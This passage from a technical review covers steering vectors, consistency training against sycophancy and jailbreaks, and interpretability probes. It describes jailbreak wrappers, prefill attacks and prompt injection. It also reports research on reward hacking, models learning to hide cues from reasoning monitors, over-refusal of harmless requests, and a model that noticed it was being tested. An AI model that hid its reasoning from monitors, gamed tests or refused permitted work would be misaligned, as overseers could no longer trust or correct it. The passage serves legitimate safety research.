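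With only 256 validation questions, luck can move a score by several points. If a method answers a fraction $p$ of $n$ questions correctly, the standard error of that fraction is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error for BiDPO on version 2 is $\sqrt{0.926 \times 0.074 / 256}$, or 1.6 percentage points. For prompting at 95%, it is 1.4 points. The standard error of the difference between them is $\sqrt{1.6^2 + 1.4^2}$, or 2.1 points. The table gives the results of the same calculation for the main comparisons. A difference of less than about two standard errors could easily be due to chance.

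| Comparison | Difference (points) | Standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1: BiDPO over 256-example prompting | 12 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Version 1: LoRA over BiDPO | 1.8 | 2.5 | 0.7 |
| Version 1: BiDPO with one example over no steering | 10.5 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Version 2: BiDPO over no steering | 17.6 | 3.2 | 5.6 |
| Version 2: 256-example prompting over BiDPO | 2.4 | 2.1 | 1.1 |

BiDPO's lead over prompting on version 1 and its improvement over the unsteered model on both versions were real. But the 2.4-point gap that led the team to end the project comes to about six questions, and the 1.5 points that BiDPO seemed to add to LoRA on version 1 were less than the team's reported standard error of 1.7 points. Because all the methods answered the same questions, counting the questions on which two methods disagreed would give a sharper test.

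In the version 2 data, BiDPO had lost its advantage over prompting, though the data don't show that it was worse. A new method that needs access to a model's internals has to offer some advantage. One remaining argument for the vector is that adding it takes almost no computation, while a prompt with 256 examples gives the model much more text to process on each query unless the system stores the results. LoRA largely removes that argument, since a developer can merge it into the weights and run the model at its usual speed.

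### Problems with the benchmark

Halfway through, the researchers began to doubt that TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions measured truthfulness. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025), which Turner posted under his forum name, explains how to answer many of the questions correctly without knowing any facts. One question asks what the song "Puff the Magic Dragon" is really about. Two of the four options, "smoking weed" and "smoking marijuana", mean the same thing. Only one option can be correct, so both must be wrong.

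A second trick is to choose the answer that looks least like the others. Turner scored 73% by applying this trick by hand, and combining the two tricks would give 79.6% in theory. When he had Gemini apply both without seeing the questions, it scored 66.6%, while GPT-4 scored 60% on the real test when it was released. HaluEval was even weaker. On its question-answering part, a rule that classified answers as made up if they were longer than 27 characters was right 93.3% of the time.

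TruthfulQA's creators responded with a version that has two answer choices per question. In *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa*, they reported that nearly all models scored higher on it than on the old version. If models had been using the old version's extra choices to eliminate answers, the old version should have been easier. They concluded that past results were probably valid.

That is a good defence of ordinary scores but a weak one for the Gemini trial, because BiDPO, LoRA and 256-example prompting all gave the model correct answers from the dataset and so a chance to learn its patterns. A vector that made Gemini look for the odd one out would have produced a large gain on TruthfulQA, little change on other tests and no benefit in free-form answers, which is roughly what happened on version 2. The one-example result raises the same suspicion, since a single update seems more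 likely to switch on a test-taking habit than to make a model more honest. Nobody has shown that the vectors worked this way. The new version may not settle the question, because *Judging by the cover*, an audit of TruthfulQA's answer pairs, found that 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with only 6% of the false ones.

Turner and Kurzeja published a list of practices that would have helped. Reading a representative sample of each dataset, including labels, would have exposed the shortcuts and the swapped HaluEval answers. Testing long answers earlier would have revealed some of the poor results sooner. They also wanted larger validation sets, because they judged that only gains of about 10% could be distinguished from noise, which made it hard to find and combine small improvements. Better automated tests would have caught faults in the underlying software that took up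 several days of engineering and spoiled some results. They also had not saved complete results for prompting on version 1, so they could not fully compare the two versions afterwards.

### Conditional steering and other untested uses

On the first hypothesis, the trial showed fairly clearly that steering did not beat simpler methods, at least on this benchmark. On the second, the vector needed far fewer parameters, but on version 2 it no longer had an advantage in the number of examples needed. The third hypothesis, on speed, was not tested. No experiment timed how long it took to get from discovering a jailbreak to a working fix, or compared a vector with a revised prompt or a small LoRA for that purpose. LoRA's gain from 16 examples suggests that it would have been a serious competitor there too.

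The team also ended the project without trying conditional steering, although they remained excited about it. The best-known version comes from *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024), which calls the method CAST. It addresses a crude side effect of ordinary steering: a vector that makes a model refuse harmful requests tends to make it refuse harmless ones as well. CAST uses two vectors. The behaviour vector $v$ does the steering, and the condition vector $c$, built from contrasting prompts such as safe and unsafe ones, represents the kind of prompt that calls for it. As *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) explains the rule, the method measures the cosine similarity between the model's current activations $h$ and $c$, then steers only if it exceeds a threshold $\theta$:

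$$h' = \begin{cases} h + \alpha v & \text{if } \cos(h, c) > \theta \\ h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\alpha$ is the steering strength. CAST checks the condition once, while the model reads the prompt. If the prompt meets it, the method adds $v$ at every later step of the answer. This arrangement comes closer to shard theory than a constant vector does, since shards too are active only some of the time.

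Applying the vector only when a condition was met could have prevented Gemini's loss on MMLU by leaving ordinary questions unsteered, but it would not have improved the vector. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* warns that a flawed refusal vector can produce inconsistent refusals even when the condition works, and that results depend heavily on settings such as the threshold. *PatchBench* (2026), a benchmark for the unintended damage that editing activations causes, tests the same refusal vector at the same strength with and without a condition. A trial on Gemini could have used the same design. It would also have needed to count the jailbreaks that failed to trigger the condition, because the model would respond to those without steering.

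### Steering and prompting on AxBench

On their own, results from one model family and one flawed test would be weak evidence that steering works less well than prompting. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025) made a much broader comparison, testing about a dozen methods on Gemma 2, Google's family of open models. The models had to work a given concept into answers to unrelated instructions. For example, a model might have to mention programming constructs while explaining how to bake a cake.

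The benchmark has lists of 500 concepts. For each concept, a method gets up to 144 training examples and is then tested on new instructions. Another language model rates every answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, for how well it follows the instruction and for fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so one low rating pulls it down sharply. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and ratings of 2, 2 and 0 give 0. A vector therefore scores badly if it produces answers that include the concept in every sentence but don't follow the instruction.

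Averaged over two model sizes and two layers in each, prompting scored 0.894 and LoRA 0.615. The best steering method, ReFT-r1, a new method that trains its vector with gradients, scored 0.543. Difference in means, which builds a vector by averaging, much as CAA does, scored 0.239. Prompting improved from about 0.7 on the 2-billion-parameter model to about 1.07 on the 9-billion one, while difference in means hardly changed. The Gemini team had seen the same pattern when their model got better at using its prompt.

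Difference in means did much better at detecting concepts. It scored 0.942 on average at recognising whether a passage contained a concept, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, compared with 0.929 for asking a language model. Wu and colleagues note that a direction which detects a concept well doesn't necessarily steer well. The detection result modestly supports CAST, whose condition vector only has to detect.

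Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that the comparison is unfair because developers train chat models specifically to follow instructions, though they grant that this matters little for most practical purposes. A developer who wants a certain behaviour has no reason to avoid the easiest method just because training favours it.

### Attempts to close the gap

Several groups have tried to build vectors that can compete. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, cite the Gemini trial as evidence that BiDPO struggles on large production models. BiDPO did even worse in their own tests, where its vectors scored about 0.2 on AxBench, no better than difference in means. The researchers suspect this is because the loss compares the steered model with the unsteered one, which keeps the steered model near its usual behaviour. AxBench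 tasks can require unusual behaviour, such as bringing programming into a cake recipe. A TruthfulQA question needs a smaller change, from one listed answer to another, which may be why BiDPO did so much better there.

Their replacement, RePS, drops that comparison and gives extra weight to responses that are unlikely under the original model. For negative steering, it removes the activations' component along the vector instead of subtracting a fixed amount. The table gives scores for single vectors at one layer of each model. The test on the 27-billion-parameter model used fewer concepts and longer answers, so scores are comparable only within a column.

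| Method | Gemma 2, 2 billion | Gemma 2, 9 billion | Gemma 3, 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.547 |
| RePS vector | 0.756 | 0.892 | 1.269 |
| Vector trained to predict the desired text | 0.663 | 0.788 | 1.228 |
| Difference in means | 0.297 | 0.322 | not tested |
| BiDPO vector | 0.199 | 0.217 | not tested |

RePS beats prompting on the smallest model and reaches a little over 80% of prompting's score on the larger two. At the other layer tested in the 9-billion-parameter model, it reaches only 58%. Training a vector with the standard objective, predicting the desired text, also achieves most of RePS's performance, so much of the improvement over the older vectors comes from careful training rather than the new loss.

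Prompting itself served as the teacher for Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*. They measured how a steering prompt changes a model's activations and found that it changes them strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others. CAA and BiDPO add the same vector everywhere. Heyman and Vandeputte's method computes a separate strength for each token:

$$h' = h + \alpha \,\max(0,\; w \cdot h + b)\, z$$

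Here $z$ is the steering vector, $\alpha$ sets the overall strength, and $w$ and $b$ are trained so that the result imitates the prompt's effect. In effect, the steering is conditioned separately on each token. The method outperformed earlier forms of activation steering and compared favourably with prompting on AxBench and on a test of personas. However, it learns from responses generated with a steering prompt, so it can reproduce a good prompt's effect with less compute or more consistently, but offers little help where no prompt works.

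Other work in 2026 has mostly narrowed the gap between steering and finetuning. Jørgensen and Hansen steered with features from sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations into many simpler components. By choosing the features more carefully, they came close to LoRA's score on AxBench, though not to prompting's. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) compared LoRA with a "shift adapter", a relative of the trained steering vector, on 500 concepts in the smallest Gemma 2 model. LoRA scored 0.914 and the shift adapter 0.867, a small difference but one unlikely to be due to chance.

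Researchers also still use BiDPO. In *Causal Activation Steering via Sparse Mediation*, Doan, Le and Nguyen (2026) trained versions that change only 10–30% of the numbers in the vector's layer and keep 97–100% of the effect on three behaviours. They used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Mistral models, which are about the size on which BiDPO first succeeded, so the result doesn't address what went wrong on Gemini. Researchers have become stricter about baselines. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026), which proposes another way of training vectors, includes prompting as a baseline in every comparison.

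The best evidence for steering comes from a situation the Gemini trial didn't test, in which the user tries to defeat the instructions. Wu and colleagues gave Gemma models 20 rules about what to avoid in their answers, then had users tell the models to ignore them. On the 27-billion-parameter model, a system prompt placed before the user's message scored 0.275 out of 2 for keeping to the rules while still answering well, and a RePS vector scored 0.734. Larger models were easier to persuade to ignore their system prompts, presumably because they follow all instructions better, including the attacker's. Without an attack, prompting still suppressed concepts better than steering, scoring 1.258 against 1.031. The attacks were also aimed at written instructions, which a vector doesn't contain, and an attacker who knew about the vector might look for text that counteracts it. Even so, Turner and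 Kurzeja had this kind of use in mind with their third hypothesis, which they never got to test. Their next project at the lab, consistency training, addressed jailbreaks by changing the model's weights.

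## Consistency training on internal activations

Consistency training is for models that respond well to a plain prompt but badly when the user adds irrelevant text. A sycophantic model may know what 2 + 2 is but still choose the wrong option after reading that a maths expert usually chooses it. A model that refuses a direct request for help building a bomb may comply with a jailbreak that asks for realistic fiction about building one. Between November 2024 and September 2025, Turner, Kurzeja and three Google DeepMind colleagues treated both failures as one problem. Because the model already responds well to the "clean" prompt, they trained it to respond the same way to the "wrapped" prompt, which adds the opinion or jailbreak text.

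Irpan and colleagues compared two ways of doing this. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) makes the model's words match, while activation consistency training (ACT), which they introduced, makes its activations match.

### Why fixed training data go stale

Developers normally deal with such failures by finetuning the model on a fixed set of prompts and approved responses. When a developer changes its guidelines, the old responses still train the model to follow the previous guidelines, a problem that Irpan and colleagues call specification staleness. If an older model wrote the responses, training on them can also make a newer model less capable, which they call capability staleness. In a post about the project, Irpan, Turner and colleagues give the example of a developer who wants the model to be more straightforward even when it refuses, and has to regenerate the dataset.

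In consistency training, the current model generates the target responses just before training starts. If the developer has changed how the model answers clean prompts, the next round of training extends that change to wrapped prompts. People still have to choose the clean prompts, design the wrappers and filter out prompts that the model handles badly.

### Matching the words: BCT

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, introduced BCT to deal with a fault in GPT-3.5's written reasoning. When a user hinted at an answer, the model would often argue for that answer without mentioning the hint. BCT has three steps:

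1. The model, with its starting weights, answers the clean prompt, and the developer saves the response $y$.
2. The developer adds the cue to the prompt.
3. Finetuning raises the probability that the model gives $y$ after the wrapped prompt.

The loss is the usual one for text, summed over the tokens $y_i$ of the saved response:

$$L_{\text{BCT}} = -\sum_i \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid p_{\text{wrapped}}, y_{<i})$$

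The response is fixed text, so no gradient passes back to the run that produced it. If the model gives "4" a probability of 0.3 after reading the expert's opinion, the loss for that token is 1.20. When training raises the probability to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.11.

BCT does not require knowing whether $y$ is correct. Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on prompts in which the user suggests an answer, then measured how much more often it chose a particular wrong answer when the prompt pointed to it. On new tasks, this excess fell from 23 percentage points to 3. On eight kinds of bias absent from training, it fell by 37% on average, compared with 12% for a control model finetuned on its own answers to clean prompts. BCT barely changed the model's sensitivity to the order of the answers, which Chua and colleagues suspect is harder to remove because the prompt contains no added text for the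 model to ignore.

### Matching the activations: ACT

Before training, Irpan and colleagues checked whether matching activations would help. They recorded the activations of Gemma 2 2B on a clean question, then ran the wrapped version and overwrote its activations with the recorded ones, which is called activation patching. When they patched every layer and prompt position, the model avoided the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%. Patching only layer 20 gave 65%.

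Patching is impractical as a defence because a deployed system has no clean copy of the user's prompt to record from. ACT instead trains the model to reach the clean activations by itself. The developer runs the model with its starting weights, $\theta_{\text{init}}$, on the clean prompt and saves the residual stream at every layer. The model in training, with weights $\theta$, then processes the wrapped prompt, and the loss is the average squared distance between the two:

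$$L_{\text{ACT}} = \mathbb{E}_{t,l}\left[\left\| h_{\theta,t,l}(p_{\text{wrapped}}) - \text{sg}\big(h_{\theta_{\text{init}},t,l}(p_{\text{clean}})\big)\right\|^2\right]$$

The average runs over all layers $l$ and all matched positions $t$. The symbol sg stands for "stop-gradient", which means training treats the clean activations as constants.

Because the prompts differ in length, ACT compares activations only on the longest run of tokens that both prompts end with. If the wrapper is a sentence in front of the question, that run covers the whole question. If a jailbreak adds text at the end, the run may include only the marker that closes the prompt. The team accepted this weakness because training was less stable when they matched every position.

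Both prompts end with the same tokens, so apart from the shift in position, the activations on those tokens can differ only because attention has carried information over from the wrapper. A loss of zero would therefore mean that the model processed the question as if the wrapper were not there. Irpan and colleagues finetuned only the attention blocks to save memory, but attention is also the natural place for this change. The model can still attend to the wrapper while it writes its response, since ACT does not train on response tokens.

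For example, suppose the prompts share their last two tokens and the model has two layers, with two numbers in each activation vector.

| Token | Layer | Clean | Wrapped | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second to last | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 1 |
| Second to last | 2 | (2, 1) | (4, 1) | 4 |
| Last | 1 | (0, 3) | (0, 3) | 0 |
| Last | 2 | (1, 1) | (2, 3) | 5 |

The distances add up to 10, so the loss is 10/4, or 2.5. For the vector in the bottom row, the gradient is $2 \times (2-1,\ 3-1)/4 = (0.5, 1)$. Backpropagation passes this on to the weights, and the update pushes both numbers down towards the clean values. The clean values are held fixed because training could otherwise also lower the loss by making them more like the wrapped ones, and the model might start giving the expert's answer to people who never mentioned an expert. In practice the team multiplied the loss by 0.0001,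 because even small gradients from activations can greatly change a model's behaviour.

ACT and steering both target activations. The correction that ACT trains the model to make, $h(p_{\text{clean}}) - h(p_{\text{wrapped}})$, is the same kind of difference as an activation addition vector, but it varies with the prompt, the layer and the position, while a steering vector is usually the same for every prompt. ACT also builds the correction into the weights. The finished model therefore runs with nothing added to its activations and no coefficient to set, but the developer can't switch the correction off for a prompt that doesn't need it.

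### Results on sycophancy

Irpan and colleagues tested both methods on four open Gemma models and on Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking turned off. They used two baselines for comparison. The first was ordinary finetuning on stale responses, which for sycophancy came from GPT-3.5. The second was DPO, with the model's response to the clean prompt as the preferred answer and its response to the wrapped prompt as the rejected one. They also tried negative preference optimization as a baseline but dropped it after failing to make it work. The training questions came from the three question sets Chua's team had used, and the test questions came from MMLU. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the model avoided the user's wrong suggestion.

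| Model | No training | Stale data | DPO | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.8 | 72.0 | 64.0 | 61.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 70.3 | 71.9 | 82.4 | 80.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 64.0 | 66.1 | 73.3 | 74.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 73.0 | 72.5 | 80.1 | 79.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 81.4 | 73.0 | 86.7 | 89.2 |

The team concluded that ACT and BCT reduce sycophancy equally well. That is fair for the Gemma models but overstates ACT's results on Gemini, where its gain of 0.7 points could be chance and the model's accuracy on ordinary MMLU questions fell from 90.3% to 87.8%. BCT gained 3.2 points on Gemini and lowered MMLU accuracy by 1.2 points. Gemini already resisted most suggestions, which left little room for either method to improve it.

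In this experiment, finetuning Gemini on stale responses from GPT-3.5 did serious damage, cutting its MMLU accuracy to 66.4%. But GPT-3.5 was a very old model by then, and the jailbreak experiments, which took their stale responses from the previous generation of Google's own models, gave mixed results. Capability staleness therefore looks like a real danger with very old data but a minor one with data a generation old. The argument about changing guidelines is plausible, but no experiment tested it by changing the guidelines between runs.

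### Results on jailbreaks

For jailbreaks, the team started from the harmful requests in a dataset called HarmBench and wrapped them in role-play, in extra text before or after the request, or in long lists of harmless requests. They kept only examples where the model refused the clean request but complied with the wrapped one, which left 830 to 1,330 per model. ClearHarm and WildguardTest then measured how often jailbreaks succeeded, including some that had not appeared in training. XSTest and WildJailbreak measured how often the model answered harmless requests that look dangerous. The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, in per cent, were:

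| Method | ClearHarm attacks succeeding | WildguardTest attacks succeeding | XSTest requests answered | WildJailbreak requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.8 | 47.2 | 89.5 | 98.1 |
| Stale data | 11.2 | 13.9 | 82.6 | 87.5 |
| DPO | 3.5 | 8.1 | 83.7 | 63.8 |
| ACT | 52.2 | 24.0 | 81.4 | 95.2 |
| BCT | 2.9 | 8.4 | 77.9 | 73.1 |

BCT cut the attack success rate on ClearHarm from 67.8% to 2.9%, but the model also began refusing about a quarter of the harmless WildJailbreak requests. Some of these refusals come from how the team chose the final model, since milder BCT settings refused less but were also less safe. The team also left out the harmless but suspicious-looking examples that developers normally mix in to prevent over-refusal.

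ACT stopped far fewer attacks. Its supposed advantage is that it causes almost no extra refusals, and the Gemma results support this. XSTest scores never fell on those models, and WildJailbreak scores fell only once, by about two points. On Gemini, the XSTest score dropped by 8 points. That is seven answers out of only 86, so it could be chance, but the drop is too large to support a claim of no effect. ACT worked much better on the older Gemma 2 27B, where it cut the success rate of ClearHarm attacks from 71.3% to 13.5%, than on Gemma 3 27B, where the rate fell only from 76.4% to 56.3%.

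The team had expected ACT either to be too hard to train or to clearly beat BCT, and they wrote that they were wrong. Overall, they recommended BCT, which is also easier to build into a production system because it doesn't need access to activations.

### Whether ACT and BCT make the same change

ACT and BCT reach similar scores, but they change the model in different ways. Irpan and colleagues tracked both losses while training Gemma 3 4B against sycophancy. BCT pushed the activations on clean and wrapped prompts further apart. ACT barely lowered the BCT loss, so matching the activations did little to make the words match.

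The two methods also led Gemini to refuse differently. When asked to play a cocky know-all and explain how to extract a drug ingredient, the BCT model dropped the role and refused, while the ACT model stayed in character and gave no usable instructions. Although the two methods work by different mechanisms, training Gemini with both losses did no better than BCT alone, with an average attack success rate of 6.6% compared with 5.7%. The team suspected that BCT's much larger gradients had outweighed ACT's.

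### When the clean answer is wrong

Consistency has no value if the model is consistently wrong, and Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their methods could make a model consistently unsafe. They therefore kept only harmful requests that the model refused when asked directly. This filter works only where a person or another model can recognise a bad response to the clean prompt.

For factual questions, BCT trains the model on its own mistakes as well as its correct answers. This usually does little harm, since the model would have made the same mistakes anyway. But when the user is right and the model's first answer is wrong, a model that has learned to disregard opinions could reject a valid correction. The team warns that models might learn to ignore too much, but their sycophancy test used only wrong suggestions, so it could not detect this.

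Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested the objection directly. They finetuned open models to misbehave in one of four ways, then applied seven kinds of consistency training. The table gives the average percentage-point change in the misbehaviour rate over 20 runs each of ACT and BCT.

| Fault induced beforehand | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) | −55.2 | −48.5 |
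| Emergent misalignment (broad misbehaviour learned from narrow bad examples) | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Reliance on misleading patterns in the data | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 | +10.0 |

ACT reduced sycophancy in only two of its 20 runs. BCT's increase was less regular and could be due to chance. Africa and Mani think consistency training tends to remove brittle habits, which show up only under particular conditions, and to strengthen habits that persist however the prompt varies. Reward hacking took many forms in their models, while sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise.

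They explain the difference from the Google DeepMind result by noting that Irpan's team started with ordinary models, whose clean responses are usually not sycophantic, while their own models were often sycophantic on clean prompts too. This may not be the full explanation, because their example of a clean prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 and contains no opinion that a model could agree with. The type of model also seems to matter. In Llama 3.1, consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points on average in base models, which have had no training as assistants, and left it practically unchanged in the assistant versions. A developer working on a finished assistant is closer to the latter case, but the result is still a good reason to fix sycophancy on clean prompts first and to rerun safety tests afterwards.

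### Replications and extensions

In the closest replication, *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained five open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. ACT removed about 96% of the effect of users' suggestions on held-out prompts. BCT removed only 22% and had no effect on jailbreaks on average, in sharp contrast to the Google DeepMind results. A lack of data may partly explain this, since the filter left 65 to 175 harmful requests per model, each with up to four wrappers. The team also trained small LoRA additions, which may have suited BCT poorly. These results support using ACT against sycophancy and suggest that BCT's success depends on how a developer sets it up.

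However, learning to ignore one kind of suggestion did not eliminate the models' general tendency to agree with users. On a different sycophancy test, where 50% would mean no sycophancy, ACT reduced their average score only from 90% to about 80%.

Gautam and colleagues also tried two methods that match other parts of the network. Attention consistency training (AttCT) matches attention patterns, and MLP consistency training (MLPCT) matches activations inside the multilayer perceptron, the other main component of each layer. Both worked well against sycophancy. AttCT reduced the success rate of ClearHarm attacks from 35% to 27% on average, although it made one Qwen model that had refused nearly everything much easier to jailbreak. In Gemma 3 4B, all three methods that match internals shifted the residual stream in similar directions, while BCT shifted it in a different one, which agrees with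 what Irpan's team saw in the losses. Copying a single mid-layer activation from a model trained on its internals into the untrained model recovered 78% of the accuracy gain on questions where only the trained model had resisted the suggestion. The trained correction therefore seems concentrated enough to transplant, like a steering vector.

ACT cannot learn from prefill attacks, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's response, such as "Yes, absolutely", and lets the model continue. A transformer's tokens can draw only on earlier tokens, so the activations on the prompt are identical with and without the attack, and the ACT loss is zero from the start. BCT trains on the response and reduced the success of these attacks to zero. It also nearly eliminated the distress that Gemma 3 27B expresses when users repeatedly reject its answers, whereas ACT made it worse. But this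 BCT training raised the model's ClearHarm attack rate from 49% to 87%, presumably because the model had learned to stay calm and keep helping. In a shorter account of the work, Gautam, Shah and colleagues recommend matching the model's internals when a wrapper surrounds an otherwise unchanged prompt, and BCT when the fault develops during the response.

*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) extends ACT to models that reason before answering, and to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the model reads. Its tests use small attacker models trained against each defended model, which makes the tests harder than fixed lists of jailbreaks. The study reports fewer successful attacks on open reasoning models.

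Reasoning models raise another problem, which Irpan's team could not have seen with Gemini's thinking turned off. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, found that BCT can teach a model to stop mentioning a cue that it still follows. The clean response never refers to the cue, so BCT penalises any mention of it. On questions where the cue did change the answer, two open models mentioned it substantially less often after BCT, which would make their reasoning less useful to anyone monitoring it. Imran and colleagues think ACT carries the same risk, but they did not test it. (David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute worked on this study and on the two by Africa and Mani and by Gautam's team, so the three are not fully independent.)

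Their alternative, rate matching consistency training, ignores the wording and compares only how often the model follows the cue. If $p$ is that rate on the wrapped prompt and $p_{\text{ref}}$ is how often the model picks the same answer on the clean one, each sampled response earns the reward

$$r = -(p - p_{\text{ref}})(T - p)$$

where $T$ is 1 if the response follows the cue and 0 if it doesn't. With rates of 40% and 5%, following the cue earns −0.21 and resisting it earns +0.14, whatever the reasoning mentions. On kinds of cue that were absent from training, this method reduced cue-following at least as much as BCT did and mostly preserved the model's habit of mentioning the cue. It needed only 64 training questions, while BCT needed about 2,000, but the model had to produce 128 responses to each version of every question.

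## Steering and probes in Google DeepMind's interpretability work

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, also works with activations. Its members did not come to this work through shard theory, although they helped with infrastructure for the Gemini steering trial. They use steering mainly as a tool in experiments, but their work on probes, which read the model's activations to detect harmful requests, has reached Gemini users.

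### Reading activations with a linear probe

Steering changes a model's activations, so it affects everything the later layers compute. A probe calculates a score from the activations without changing them, so it doesn't affect the model's computation.

The simplest kind is the linear probe. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, start from a version that averages over the whole prompt. If $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the activations at one layer for a prompt of $n$ tokens, the probe's estimate that the prompt is harmful is

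$$p = \sigma\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j + b\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, as before. Training adjusts only the vector $w$ and the number $b$, using prompts that people have labelled harmful or harmless. The language model's own weights stay as they are. In use, the system flags a prompt if $p$ exceeds a chosen threshold.

Suppose $w = (2, -1, 1)$ and $b = -1$, and a three-token prompt has the activations $(1, 0, 1)$, $(0, 1, 0)$ and $(2, 1, 1)$. The tokens score 3, −1 and 4, which average 2. Adding $b$ gives 1, and $\sigma(1)$ is 0.73, so a system with a threshold of 0.5 flags the prompt.

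Someone could also steer with $w$ by adding it to each activation vector. This would raise every token's score by $w \cdot w = 6$, but it might barely change the model's answer. The probe can rely on anything that tends to accompany harmful requests, including information that has little effect on what the model writes. This would explain why difference-in-means vectors did much better on AxBench at detecting concepts than at steering.

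### Features from sparse autoencoders

A linear probe needs labelled examples of the thing it should detect, and contrastive activation addition needs pairs of answers. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs neither. It learns a large collection of directions from ordinary activations, and researchers then work out what each direction represents. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, define it with two equations:

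$$f = \text{JumpReLU}_\theta(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The first equation turns an activation vector $x$ into a much longer list $f$. JumpReLU sets every entry below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. The second equation approximates $x$ from the few entries that remain. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction $d_i$ in activation space, and the matching entry $f_i$ gives the amount of that direction in $x$. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the number of non-zero entries.

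For example, suppose the activations are $(3, 4)$ and the available directions are $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$ and $d_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$. The SAE could rebuild the activations exactly as $3d_1 + 4d_2$, with two non-zero entries, or as $5d_3$, with one. The penalty is lower for the second. If $d_3$ were active almost only on sarcastic text, a researcher might label it "sarcasm" and add a multiple of it to the activations to make the model more sarcastic. Adding $2d_3$ would change the activations to $(4.2, 5.6)$.

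Steering with a feature is the same operation as activation addition, but the vector comes from a different source. The user no longer has to write contrasting prompts, but does have to find the right direction among many thousands. The feature's label also comes from the text where it is active, which is evidence about what the feature detects rather than what adding it does. A feature that is active on sarcastic text might only indicate that the user is being sarcastic, in which case adding it might not change the tone of the reply.

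### Gemma Scope 2

Training SAEs for a whole model takes far more compute than making a steering vector, so the team has published a ready-made set. Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It includes SAEs for every layer of the base and chat versions, with separate sets for the residual stream, the attention output and the output of the multilayer perceptron (MLP). The smaller SAEs have about 16,000 directions and the standard large ones about 262,000. At four depths, there are also residual stream SAEs with up to a million.

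For steering, Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends the residual stream SAEs at 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through the model. It suggests 262,000 directions, with 30 to 60 active at a time, for most users. The chat versions should also suit experiments on assistants better than SAEs trained only on web text, because the team finetuned them on Gemma models' responses to prompts from open chat datasets.

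Researchers can use the other tools in the release to follow a computation through several steps. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input using sparse features, which lets researchers trace how one feature contributes to another. Crosscoders are used to find features spread over several layers. The licence allows anyone to reuse and adapt the weights. Neuronpedia's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) has an interactive demonstration that lets people explore safety-relevant features in the 27-billion-parameter chat model without running anything themselves.

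A release like this matters more to outside researchers than to the lab. University researchers can't train SAEs on this scale for every experiment, and they have no access to Gemini's activations. By then, the team had stopped prioritizing basic SAE research.

### The turn to pragmatic interpretability

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Nanda's team published three weeks before it announced Gemma Scope 2, gives the reasons. The team once hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks almost completely. It now picks a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, finds a measurable proxy task on today's models, and tries the simplest methods first. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda in September 2025, had already reported Nanda's view that the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead.

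SAEs were the main disappointment. The team spent much of 2024 on them and judged its progress by how accurately an SAE could rebuild activations with a given number of active features. In hindsight, it could not tell what a better score was useful for. It learned more from practical tests. The researchers had expected probes built on SAE features to handle unfamiliar data better than ordinary probes, but they mostly did not. One outside study found SAE features better for detecting personal information, though not when the data were only in English. Results on unlearning were also poor. The team still thinks SAEs are useful for finding things nobody was looking for, such as a goal that someone has hidden in a model. When researchers already know what they want to study, it recommends building a dataset for it.

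The post's leading example of a simple method is a steering experiment by Anthropic. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour on its existing tests had fallen to 0%, but the model had also become good at noticing that it was being tested. Anthropic subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, and the rate rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single contrasting pair of prompts, the original ActAdd recipe, and SAE features did not beat it. Nanda's team cautions that the vector might also contain something related to misalignment, in which case subtracting it would have caused some of the bad behaviour it seemed to reveal. The team doubts that this happened here, but the caution applies to steering experiments in general.

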